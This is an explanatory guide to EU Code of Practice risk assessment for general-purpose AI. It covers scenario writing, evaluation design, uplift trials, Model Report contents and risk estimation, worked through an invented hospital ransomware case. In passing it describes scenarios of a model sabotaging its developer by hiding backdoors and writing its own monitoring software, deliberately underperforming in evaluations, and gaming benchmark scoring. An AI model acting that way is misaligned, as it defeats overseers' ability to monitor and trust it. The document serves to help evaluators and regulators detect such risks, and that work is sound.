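The hospital scenario has an attacker, a victim and a fairly clear end. Many scenarios for loss of control and harmful manipulation lack at least one of these. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, which some AI risks do not have.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the model itself often takes the place of the attacker. The signatory therefore describes the model's capabilities and propensities instead of a criminal's skills and budget. It also replaces the description of paid access with one of the model's job, the systems it can change and the people who supervise it. METR's company sabotage scenario covers some of these details well. In it, the model carries out much of an AI company's internal work under loose human supervision, and has written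 most of the software that monitors it. It then hides backdoors (secret ways to control a system) in models that businesses and governments use. The scenario leaves out how many customers this affects and what happens to them.

For misuse scenarios, the signatory mostly has to ask whether the model can help, since the attacker supplies the motive. For company sabotage, it has to ask both whether the model could do it and whether it would. The second question is much harder to test, particularly if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR's capability concealment scenario, in which a model deliberately underperforms during evaluations, therefore matters for every other risk on the list. If that scenario is plausible for a given model, a low score in the hospital scenario is much less reassuring.

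The Code's four risk headings do not neatly separate misuse from loss of control. Two of METR's loss-of-control scenarios involve malicious people: customers who use the model to train dangerous models of their own, and state hackers who steal it. The Code's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers accidents as well as attacks. It makes more sense to choose the parts of a scenario based on who or what causes the harm than on its heading.

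Harmful manipulation can take two quite different forms under Appendix 1.4. If the target is a high-stakes decision-maker, the scenario can name the person's role, the decision and the date, much like a misuse scenario. If the target is a large population, there may be no single event at all. People's beliefs might shift slowly over thousands of conversations, with or without a campaigner behind it, and they may have other reasons to change their minds. The signatory would need to specify:

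- the population and how long it uses the model;
- the belief or behaviour that changes, and by how much;
- a comparison group, so that it can separate the model's effect from everything else.

Few organisations seem to have worked out how to write manipulation scenarios. METR still had none in November, and in an earlier version it described its own draft risk tier as vague. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover manipulation, but have tested it mainly on cyber-attacks and do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption. Slow manipulation of a population seems fairly close to that category. CADE reported that the Signatory Taskforce has discussed manipulation scenarios, which suggests that signatories want help with them too.

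### How scenarios go wrong

"A malicious actor uses the model to disrupt healthcare" is too vague for a test to prove wrong. If the model scored badly on one task, the actor might use it for another, and if it scored well, nobody could say how much more likely the harm had become. The best sign that a scenario is too vague is that no one on the team can name a result that would make them revise it. Another sign is the use of words such as "significantly", which Murray and colleagues point out make predictions hard to falsify. The Code uses that word in describing three of the four specified risks, so a signatory that copies its scenarios from Appendix 1.4 will make them vague too. Under cyber offence, for example, the Code refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

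A company can also write a scenario to fit the tests it already has. For example, a company with a good benchmark for finding software flaws might end the invented hospital scenario at the entry step. The scenario and the evidence would then match perfectly, but only because the company had cut out spread, encryption and extortion. Five people negotiating with 20 hospitals might need the model's help most with extortion, which the benchmark does not test. A scenario is suspect if every step has a ready-made test, or if it ends with something the model can do instead of with harm to someone. Reusing an old test is fine if it fits. The team should list all the steps first and then mark those it has no test for.

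Missing pathways are harder to notice, because the existing scenarios may all be good. Murray and colleagues explain that safety engineers look for missing pathways in two directions. An event tree starts from an initial event and follows its possible consequences, while a fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. Working forwards from the invented criminals leads naturally to an attack on one hospital after another. Working backwards from "20 hospitals cannot treat patients" might also lead to a supplier they all share, whose failure would affect them together. The supplier is a different target with different defences, so it probably needs its own scenario.

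A signatory can also check its scenarios against its own records. If it has identified one of the 37 sources in Appendix 1.3 as relevant to its model, at least one scenario should involve that source. Every serious incident or near miss should fit a scenario. If every actor in the scenarios is a lone criminal, the team has probably not thought about insiders, states or the model itself. The AI Office sees less of this material, so it will have more trouble spotting gaps.

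Some pathways will become visible only once people use the model. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office used the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, to discuss how information on real-world use could support systemic risk assessments. The most useful information for writing scenarios would be a pattern of misuse that no existing scenario covers, because the signatory could then write one for it.

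## Choosing, running and recording evaluations

The invented hospital scenario has five steps (reconnaissance, entry, spread, encryption and extortion), and no single test covers them all. Measure 3.2 lets the signatory choose its methods, as long as they suit the model and the systemic risk and the evaluations are at least state of the art. Samwald and colleagues list question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies, simulations, substitutes for tests that would involve classified material, and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour.

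The signatory must also draw on outside information, such as incident records and expert interviews, when it designs the tests. Past ransomware cases would be the obvious starting point for the hospital scenario. If the criminals in those cases mostly got in with stolen passwords, a test of the model's ability to find software flaws would cover only a minor route into the network.

The strict standards in Appendix 3 apply to the full assessment, which a signatory must carry out at least before placing the model on the market. Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that the signatory sets, for instance after a given amount of training compute. These need not meet the Appendix 3 standards, so a simple automated test is enough. A surprising result may be a reason to bring the full assessment forward.

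### What each method can show

Question sets test what a model knows. They cost little to run, are quick to repeat and make it easy to compare models. But a model that knows how ransomware spreads may not be able to spread it, so a question set is only a proxy for any step in the scenario. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes to which the EU belongs, advises evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the capability itself, is merely related to it, or predicts some later outcome. If it is merely related, they should use threat models and expert judgement to build evidence for the connection. The guidance also warns that deciding to automate grading can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score.

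Question sets are most useful when the model does badly, because a model that fails an easy knowledge test probably cannot help much with the attack, whereas a pass leaves the question open. The strongest models now rarely fail. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported that they outscored all its human experts on knowledge tests. Results were also strong, but less conclusive, on tasks the model had to carry out as an agent. Evaluators call a test "saturated" when it no longer separates the best models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months".

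A task suite tests whether a model can complete tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, which gives direct evidence about a skill. The tasks are usually isolated, though, and Axios describes earlier cyber benchmarks as staged, predictable challenges or searches for flaws that someone had already fixed. A criminal also has to work out which system is weak and then make use of the access.

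Simulations combine the tasks. In a cyber range, a practice network for attack exercises, the model has to move from one machine to the next, and an early mistake can make later steps fail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges in which the attacker already has initial access to the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the ranges in AISI's tests, one of which has 32 steps. Ranges like these provide little evidence about how an attacker would gain initial access. They are also slow to run, so companies may have only a few runs to report.

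Red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make the model do something harmful, is the natural way to test safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to assess their safeguards against such attacks, and to do so more thoroughly the more the acceptance decision depends on them. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but is much less able to rule one out, because the next attacker may have a better idea or more time.

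A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Of the five methods, it comes closest to testing the hospital scenario's claim that the group could not succeed without the model. However, it is slow and expensive, and the result depends heavily on who takes part.

### The largest wet-lab trial so far

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with complex laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to complete five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet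 and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Neither group received a protocol or guidance on which materials to use.

The main endpoint was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with effects ranging from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to more than a doubling.

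The interval is so wide because few people succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

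A signatory could cite the trial in a Model Report as evidence that high scores on biology benchmarks do not translate directly into success by novices. The researchers picked the models for their benchmark results, but the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Safety classifiers were off, so they cannot explain the weak result.

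The trial cannot support the claim that models give novices no help, because its "no significant difference" was a difference of one person, and the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 1.4 estimate does not reliably support a claim of modest uplift either, because the team chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, and its interval is consistent with no effect.

The trial also provides little evidence about people with laboratory training, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking the right follow-up questions. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the trial did not include newer models or tools that automate laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". For a new model, the trial is therefore background, which Measure 3.1 calls model-independent information,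 and the signatory still has to evaluate its own model.

The low success rates matter when planning an uplift study of the hospital scenario. If almost no team of ordinary criminals could complete the attack even with help, the study would have to be very large to learn much from comparing completion rates. A better design would use a small pilot to find out how hard the exercise is, then record how far each team got.

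### The coverage table

A coverage table lists each step of a scenario with the tests relevant to it. The Code does not require one, but it is probably the easiest way to spot steps that lack evidence. The company in the example has a question set on cyber security, a suite of 50 vulnerability tasks and a 32-step simulated network attack that starts inside the network and ends with encryption. The company and all the results below are invented.

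| Step | Test and invented result | What the test leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | None | Whether the model helps the group choose and study 20 hospitals |
| Entry | Vulnerability tasks: 30 of 50 solved. The question set is a proxy | Other ways in, such as stolen passwords |
| Spread | Simulated attack: 0 of 10 runs finished. The question set is a proxy | Whether a person could get the model past the point where it stopped |
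| Encryption | The same simulated attack | How the model would do if it started at this step |
| Extortion | None | Whether the model helps five people negotiate with 20 hospitals |

The score of 30 out of 50 is worrying, while the zero looks reassuring. A company might be tempted to rely on the zero because the simulation is the more realistic test. But ten runs are very few. If the true chance of finishing a run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The largest *p* that would still produce ten failures at least 5% of the time solves:

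(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Zero successes in 10 runs is compatible, at the one-sided 95% level, with a true success rate of about 26%. That rate, roughly one success in four attempts, might be high enough for a group with 20 targets. The company would need 59 runs without a success to bring the upper limit below 5%.

The calculation accounts only for chance. It assumes that the company ran the model as well as an attacker would, and if the company gave the model too little computing time or poor tools, the true success rate could be higher than 26%. The count of zero successes also leaves out partial progress. A run that fails at step 3 and one that fails at step 31 both count as failures, but a criminal with ordinary skills might be able to finish the attack by hand from step 31. The company should record the furthest step reached in each run and, if it can, start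 some runs from later steps.

For each of the two empty rows, the company needs to decide whether to build a test or to state that it has no evidence on that step and allow for the gap when it judges the risk. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French evaluation institute INESIA for evaluators with limited resources, which is to work out first which decision the test will inform and which results would change the next step. By that standard, extortion seems worth testing before reconnaissance, because a model that did it well might change the company's view of the whole scenario. The test could be a role-play in which people who have handled real ransom negotiations play the hospitals.

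### Validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible for the test setting and that no flaw in the method undermines it. The glossary's examples include using large enough samples, keeping test data out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions and reading the transcripts. A model that has seen the 50 vulnerability tasks during training might solve 30 of them from memory. To address this problem, SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and compares the scores on it with scores on its other tasks.

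Models can also pass a test without showing the skill it is meant to measure. The instructions in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated networks, require the model to reach each machine by exploiting it, and rule out planting the success marker through the software running the simulation. A score that included such shortcuts would overstate the model's ability to attack a real network. To find them, the company has to check the scoring and read what the model did.

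External validity means the results are a good enough guide to how the model would behave outside the test. The glossary suggests documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. For the simulated hospital attack, the company would have to say whether anyone was defending the network, whether the machines ran the old software common in hospitals, and whether alarms had any consequences. Some of these differences make the test easier than a real attack and others make it harder, so just calling the simulation "simplified" would not help the reader much.

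Reproducibility means that someone else could repeat the evaluation and get consistent results. For each pairing of model and agent software, *AgentCyberRange* lists the software version, the model checkpoint and the service that ran it. However, it gives a dated snapshot for GPT-5.5 but only the model name for Claude Opus 4.7, which would be less useful if the developer later changed the model behind that name. Under the Code's glossary, providers can also show reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation.

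These aims can conflict. A tightly controlled test is easy to repeat but may not resemble a real attack, while a realistic study with human participants is expensive to run and to repeat. A signatory would do better to use both kinds and report the weaknesses of each than to look for one test that meets every standard.

### Elicitation to match the attacker

A model may score poorly only because the testers used it badly. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk that testers fail to bring out the model's abilities or that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming. It mentions fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting the model's computing time per task, rate limits, tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act in several steps).

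An evaluation needs to give the model at least the resources that the scenario's misuse actors could give it. The five invented criminals have EUR 50,000 for 20 hospitals, or EUR 2,500 per hospital, and three months to try different prompts. A test that stopped each run after EUR 50 of computing time would give the model far less than they could. Such limits affect real results. Help Net Security reports that, according to AISI's researchers, removing the cap on tokens (the units of text a model processes) would raise success rates in their cyber tests so much that the researchers could no longer reliably estimate the length of task a model can complete.

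Beyond that minimum, elicitation must be state of the art and match how the signatory expects customers to use the model, including the tools that come with it. This partly protects the assessment from scenarios with unrealistically weak attackers, because a company cannot justify crude prompting by saying that the attackers in its scenario have only ordinary skills.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with the elicitation that eight developers reported for their models. The reported methods include flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some chemical and biological tests, counting a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Counting the best of several attempts makes sense when an attacker can retry without consequences, but less so for a step such as encryption, where a failed attempt might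 alert the hospital.

Good elicitation also makes models harder to compare. A company that tunes its prompts for the new model but reuses old ones for last year's model will exaggerate the improvement. NAAIMES recommends scoring every model the same way, but allowing prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators who adjust the test as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

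### Who runs the tests, and for how long

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Indicative qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, development of a published and recognised evaluation method for the risk, or three years of work in the field. A team for the hospital scenario would need people who understand network attacks and, ideally, someone who knows how hospitals run their computer systems.

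The team must also have enough access, information, computing power, staff and engineering support. Where appropriate, this access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because testers could otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Appendix 3.4 gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. Shorter testing is therefore not automatically a breach, but a company that allowed much less time would need a good reason.

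Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own teams. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, under the test in Appendix 2.2.
- The signatory has failed to find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying those it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

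A public call followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to sign contracts. A company that starts looking for evaluators a month before release will struggle to do both. A company in a hurry could be tempted to use the second exception, but the words "early search efforts" should make that hard if it started late.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, takes a more relaxed view than the Code. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes third-party assessments as something that firms use "where appropriate", whereas the Code requires them unless a signatory fits one of the exceptions.

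Outside testing can be short. SecureBio had access to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. It did not need time to design evaluations because it already had its own, and it may have spent longer on the analysis than on the testing. But six weekdays leaves little time to improve elicitation or repeat a test that gave a surprising result.

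The glossary defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. This does not seem to rule out payment for the work, but it makes the terms of payment important. SecureBio accepts funding for its costs in some engagements and none in others. It discloses which, and the funding never depends on the results. It also writes its own public reports. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot have unfavourable findings removed.

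### What the Model Report must record

Measure 7.3(1)(e) covers "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so a company may not report only the tests with reassuring results. Points (f) and (g) add samples of the model's work and a description of the resources the testers had. The table applies these requirements to the invented example of a simulated attack.

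| Required in the report | Possible entry for the simulated attack (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| How the company ran the evaluation | Ten separate runs, the conditions for each, and the rule for ending a run |
| Tests and tasks | The 32 steps in order, starting inside the network and ending with encryption |
| Scoring | A run succeeds only if it finishes all 32 steps; the furthest step also appears for each run |
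| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and computing limits, and how they compare with what five criminals could afford |
| Comparisons | People of ordinary skill on the same network, where such a baseline makes sense; other versions of the model; other settings |
| Samples | Inputs and outputs from at least five runs chosen at random, plus any other run that materially affected the company's view of the risk |
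| Access and resources | What the internal and external teams had, such as model versions, time, staff and computing power |

The samples must be random, so the company cannot pick the five runs in which the model performed worst. The AI Office can ask for more, and whether five are enough depends mainly on whether they allow adequate checking. External evaluators may send the description of their access and resources straight to the AI Office when the company files its report, so they can tell the office directly if they had too little time.

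Point (d) also requires comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. For the hospital scenario, the company would need results from both the version it plans to sell and a version that does not refuse to write malware. With results from only the version it plans to sell, a reader could not tell whether a low score reflected weak abilities or a filter that criminals might get past.

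### Reporting standards that fill the gaps

The Code lists what to report but provides no form for it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed one, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies advised on it. Reviewers give a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

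| Topic | Code, Measure 7.3(1) | STREAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link to a threat | Not express for each evaluation | The threat model and capability each test concerns, and why the test suits them |
| Meaning of a score | Not express | Which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the company set them beforehand |
| Human baseline | Comparison "where applicable" | Who the people were and how they performed, or why there is no baseline and what replaces it |
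| Uncertainty | Not express, though rigour requires it | The number of runs and a measure of uncertainty |
| Examples | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation | At least one, and whether it is typical |
| Disagreement | Not express | Any notable dispute over what the results mean |

The second row would probably improve Model Reports the most. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a company declares before testing that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill and would call for more tests. If the invented company had written down before testing what 0 of 10 would mean, it would have had to consider the 26% when it had no result to defend.

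STREAM has limits as a template for the Code. Its first version does not cover cyber-attacks, although the paper suggests that it would be fairly easy to extend. It gives credit only for information in a single document, whereas the Code lets a Model Report refer to material that the AI Office already has. It also judges only the reporting, so a badly designed test could earn full marks if the company described it honestly and in detail. Tom Reed, a co-author of STREAM, and two colleagues have since applied STREAM to the public reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

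Newer work covers more than one risk area. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information about a benchmark, a particular test run and the model into one record, which software fills in from existing sources so companies do not have to complete another form. Anka Reuel was a vice-chair for the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The team applied the system to more than 100,000 public results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as a generation setting or the prompt format. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

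Those figures describe public leaderboards, papers and company pages, so they do not show how complete confidential Model Reports are. But they suggest that copying published scores into a Model Report would not be enough to meet Measure 7.3. Evaluation Cards also start from the benchmark, while the AI Office needs to know why a score matters for a particular harm. A signatory could therefore use the cards for the test details and add the threat-related criteria from STREAM.

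Two other documents address parts of the record. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which SecureBio follows, covers outside evaluators' access, independence and disclosure. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by who should see it. Key findings and public benchmark results can go to everyone, fully specified threat models and detailed methods go to trusted networks, and a model's specific weaknesses stay private. A signatory could use these tiers for its published summary, but not for the Model Report itself.

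There is less guidance for the simulations and agent tasks that matter most to the hospital scenario. NAAIMES does not cover agentic evaluations, red-teaming or uplift studies, and AISI says that the network's next best practices will give particular attention to agentic capabilities. Until those are published, a signatory reporting a simulated attack has to adapt standards written mainly for question sets.

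## Justifying that a systemic risk is acceptable

The invented company in the hospital scenario now has test results for three of the five steps, but none of them measures harm. To release the model, the company has to use those results to justify a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Modelling the route to harm

Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling by methods that are at least state of the art, but does not name any. For cyber-attacks, a detailed public example comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They apply their general method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, multiplying its four factors in each:

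expected harm per year = number of groups × attacks per group per year × probability that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

The estimated damage from ransomware attacks made without AI on small businesses is about $102 million a year. This assumes that 10 groups each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per successful attack.

The 6.4% is also a product. The team split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimated the chance of completing each step for an attacker who had completed the one before. Getting into the network has a 60% chance, running malicious code 50%, gaining administrator rights 70%, and so on:

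0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, help with a hard step raises the overall success rate far more than help with an easy one. An AI model that raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 75% would increase the overall rate by half, to 9.6%. Raising the chance of stealing data from 85% to 100% would increase it only to 7.5%.

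The method assumes that every step is necessary and that each one either works or fails. Real attackers can partly succeed at a step or try something else. The method also needs a number for every step, including those without a test. If the company in the hospital example left extortion out of its model, it would in effect be assuming that the AI makes no difference to the negotiations. Murray and colleagues found no good benchmark for ransom negotiations, so they used one made up of hacking challenges, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well criminals could encrypt the victim's files. They acknowledge that the fit is poor.

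The Code expects signatories to go back and forth between risk modelling and testing where necessary. If the risk model shows that the result depends heavily on extortion, the company has good reason to build the missing test for it before making any estimates.

### Words, bands or numbers

Measure 3.4 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to estimate a systemic risk's probability and severity, but lets them choose the format. The table applies the different formats to the hospital scenario, using invented entries.

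| Format | Example in the Code | Hospital scenario (invented) | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | "moderate" or "critical" | "High" | Readers cannot tell what evidence would change it |
| Matrix in words | "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high" | Very likely, high impact | Wide categories can hide large changes |
| Matrix in numbers | "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage" | 7–12% chance per attack, EUR 100 million per success | The range rests on judgement |
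| Probability distribution | Named, without an example | A curve of possible yearly losses | Takes the most work and can look more precise than the evidence |

A matrix can fail to show an increase in risk that the company needs to report. Suppose that criminals without the model launch 40 attacks a year, each with a 5% chance of success. If the attacks are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds in a given year. With the model, suppose they launch 50 attacks with a 7% chance each, which raises that figure to 97%. Both figures would probably count as "very likely", so if each success does the same damage, the scenario stays in the same cell of the matrix even though the expected damage has risen by 75%.

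Bands are better suited to rare events with little history. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a proposal that combines six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with nine bands of likelihood to give ten risk levels. For a pandemic that a model might help cause, a band may be the most precise estimate anyone can justify. Ransomware has years of incident records, so a rating of "moderate" without an explanation is harder to defend.

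Measure 3.4 expressly accepts qualitative estimates, which suggests that "at least state-of-the-art" estimation does not require numbers, even though quantitative models are at the forefront of the research. The researchers also advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. A signatory that gives a qualitative estimate should still be able to show its reasoning, which for cyber offence will usually involve some arithmetic.

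### The estimate for the hospital scenario

In the table, one attack is a campaign against 20 hospitals by a group like the five criminals, and each successful attack causes EUR 100 million in damage. All the figures are invented.

| | Attacks per year | Chance of success | Expected successes | Expected damage | Added by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the model | 40 | 5% | 2 | EUR 200 million | – |
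| With the model, lower estimate | 50 | 7% | 3.5 | EUR 350 million | EUR 150 million |
| With the model, higher estimate | 50 | 12% | 6 | EUR 600 million | EUR 400 million |

The ten extra attacks would add only EUR 50 million at the old success rate. The rest of the increase comes from the higher success rate, with each percentage point adding another EUR 50 million a year. Using a success rate of 12% instead of 7% therefore adds EUR 250 million, which is more than all the damage without the model.

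Neither 7% nor 12% can be calculated from the test results. The model solved 60% of the vulnerability tasks, but these were isolated exercises. It failed all ten runs of the simulated attack, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, but that rate is for a model working alone from inside the network. The company needs the success rate of five people using the model against real hospitals, which it has not measured directly.

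The estimate therefore requires judgment, and two experts who have seen the same results can disagree without either making an obvious mistake. One might say 7%, reasoning that groups like this one already buy stolen passwords, so a model that finds software flaws saves them some time but gives them few new opportunities. Another might think that the flaws would let the group into hospitals it could not otherwise reach, and that a person could take over wherever the model got stuck, and so say 12%.

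### How researchers turn scores into probabilities

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes a pilot of a more systematic way to turn benchmark results into risk estimates. The pilot covered one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group develops malware and installs it. Its baseline was a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. Cybersecurity experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, which the fastest human teams had solved in between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one a model could solve, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model. They had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, discuss it with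 their group and revise it.

The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models available at the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. These figures rest on very few people, since only seven experts answered every question and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. The tasks also came in order of difficulty, which some participants thought had raised their estimates.

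The second range is wide largely because the two discussion groups disagreed. One group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves difficult hacking challenges would help them a lot. The other thought that these challenges are separate, well-defined puzzles, whereas building real malware means handling many connected problems at once. Another benchmark of the same kind would not settle this, because the groups already agreed on what the model could do. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies.

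The later study of nine attacks used a longer procedure. Nine experts estimated the factors in the small-business ransomware model in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for this one scenario, so the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. The model answered as five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

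In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and AI estimates, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's.

Murray and colleagues combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The table shows the simulated yearly damage in the ransomware scenario, from 100,000 draws based on the AI's estimates.

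| What attackers can use | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves every task in the two benchmarks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the upper figure is about 200 times the lower one. The most likely figure is almost identical to the $102 million baseline, although the two are not strictly comparable because the baseline is a simple multiplication. By reporting only the most likely figure, a company could claim that the AI models of 2025 added nothing, while reporting only the 95th percentile could cause a panic.

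Some of the results reflect how the estimates were made more than the threat itself. With the AI models of 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason for the falls, according to the researchers, is that the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the threat is unchanged. The risk models also leave out safeguards and any improvement in defences, which tends to make the estimates too high.

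Researchers have used similar methods outside cyber offence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* cites work by Righetti (2025), who uses historical studies, expert judgement and forecasting to estimate the probability and damage of bioterrorism from capability evaluations. Bioterrorist attacks are much rarer than ransomware attacks, so the baseline is probably much weaker.

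For now, signatories would do better to copy the procedure than the numbers. Experts should write down their estimates and reasons before they hear anyone else's, and the Model Report should keep any disagreement that remains. In the hospital example, averaging the two experts' estimates of 7% and 12% and reporting 9.5%, or EUR 275 million in added damage, would hide their disagreement about how hospital attacks work.

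### Applying a risk tier

Measure 4.1 requires tiers for the four specified risks. For other systemic risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Framework also describes the safeguards the signatory would need at each tier, so reaching a tier does not automatically block a release.

The company must define at least one tier that its model has not reached. If the model reaches the highest tier, the company has to define another, which makes it plan ahead. Because every compliant report includes an unreached tier, having one is not evidence of safety unless the company explains why it set the tier at that level.

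In this invented example, the company's tier for cyber offence is finishing the simulated attack in at least half of runs. The model finished it in none of ten runs. If its true success rate were 50%, it would fail all ten about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). As long as the testers elicited the model's best performance, the company can be confident that the model has not reached the tier.

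The estimated harm still ranges from EUR 150 million to EUR 400 million a year, because both experts already knew about the ten failures when they chose their figures. A company could correctly report "tier not reached" while its own experts believed that the model might triple the damage from these attacks.

### Capability tiers and harm scenarios

Defining tiers by capability makes sense because a company can measure capabilities before release, in its own laboratory, and two teams that run the same test should get similar results. By contrast, nobody can directly measure how many ransomware groups will exist next year.

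However, harm can change while capability stays the same. If criminals launched 100 attacks a year instead of 50, expected successes at a 7% success rate would double from 3.5 to 7. But if most hospitals kept secure offline backups, a model above the tier might do less damage than a weaker model does today. Murray and colleagues object to the usual approach, in which a given capability triggers a given set of safeguards, because companies that never estimate the risk cannot tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

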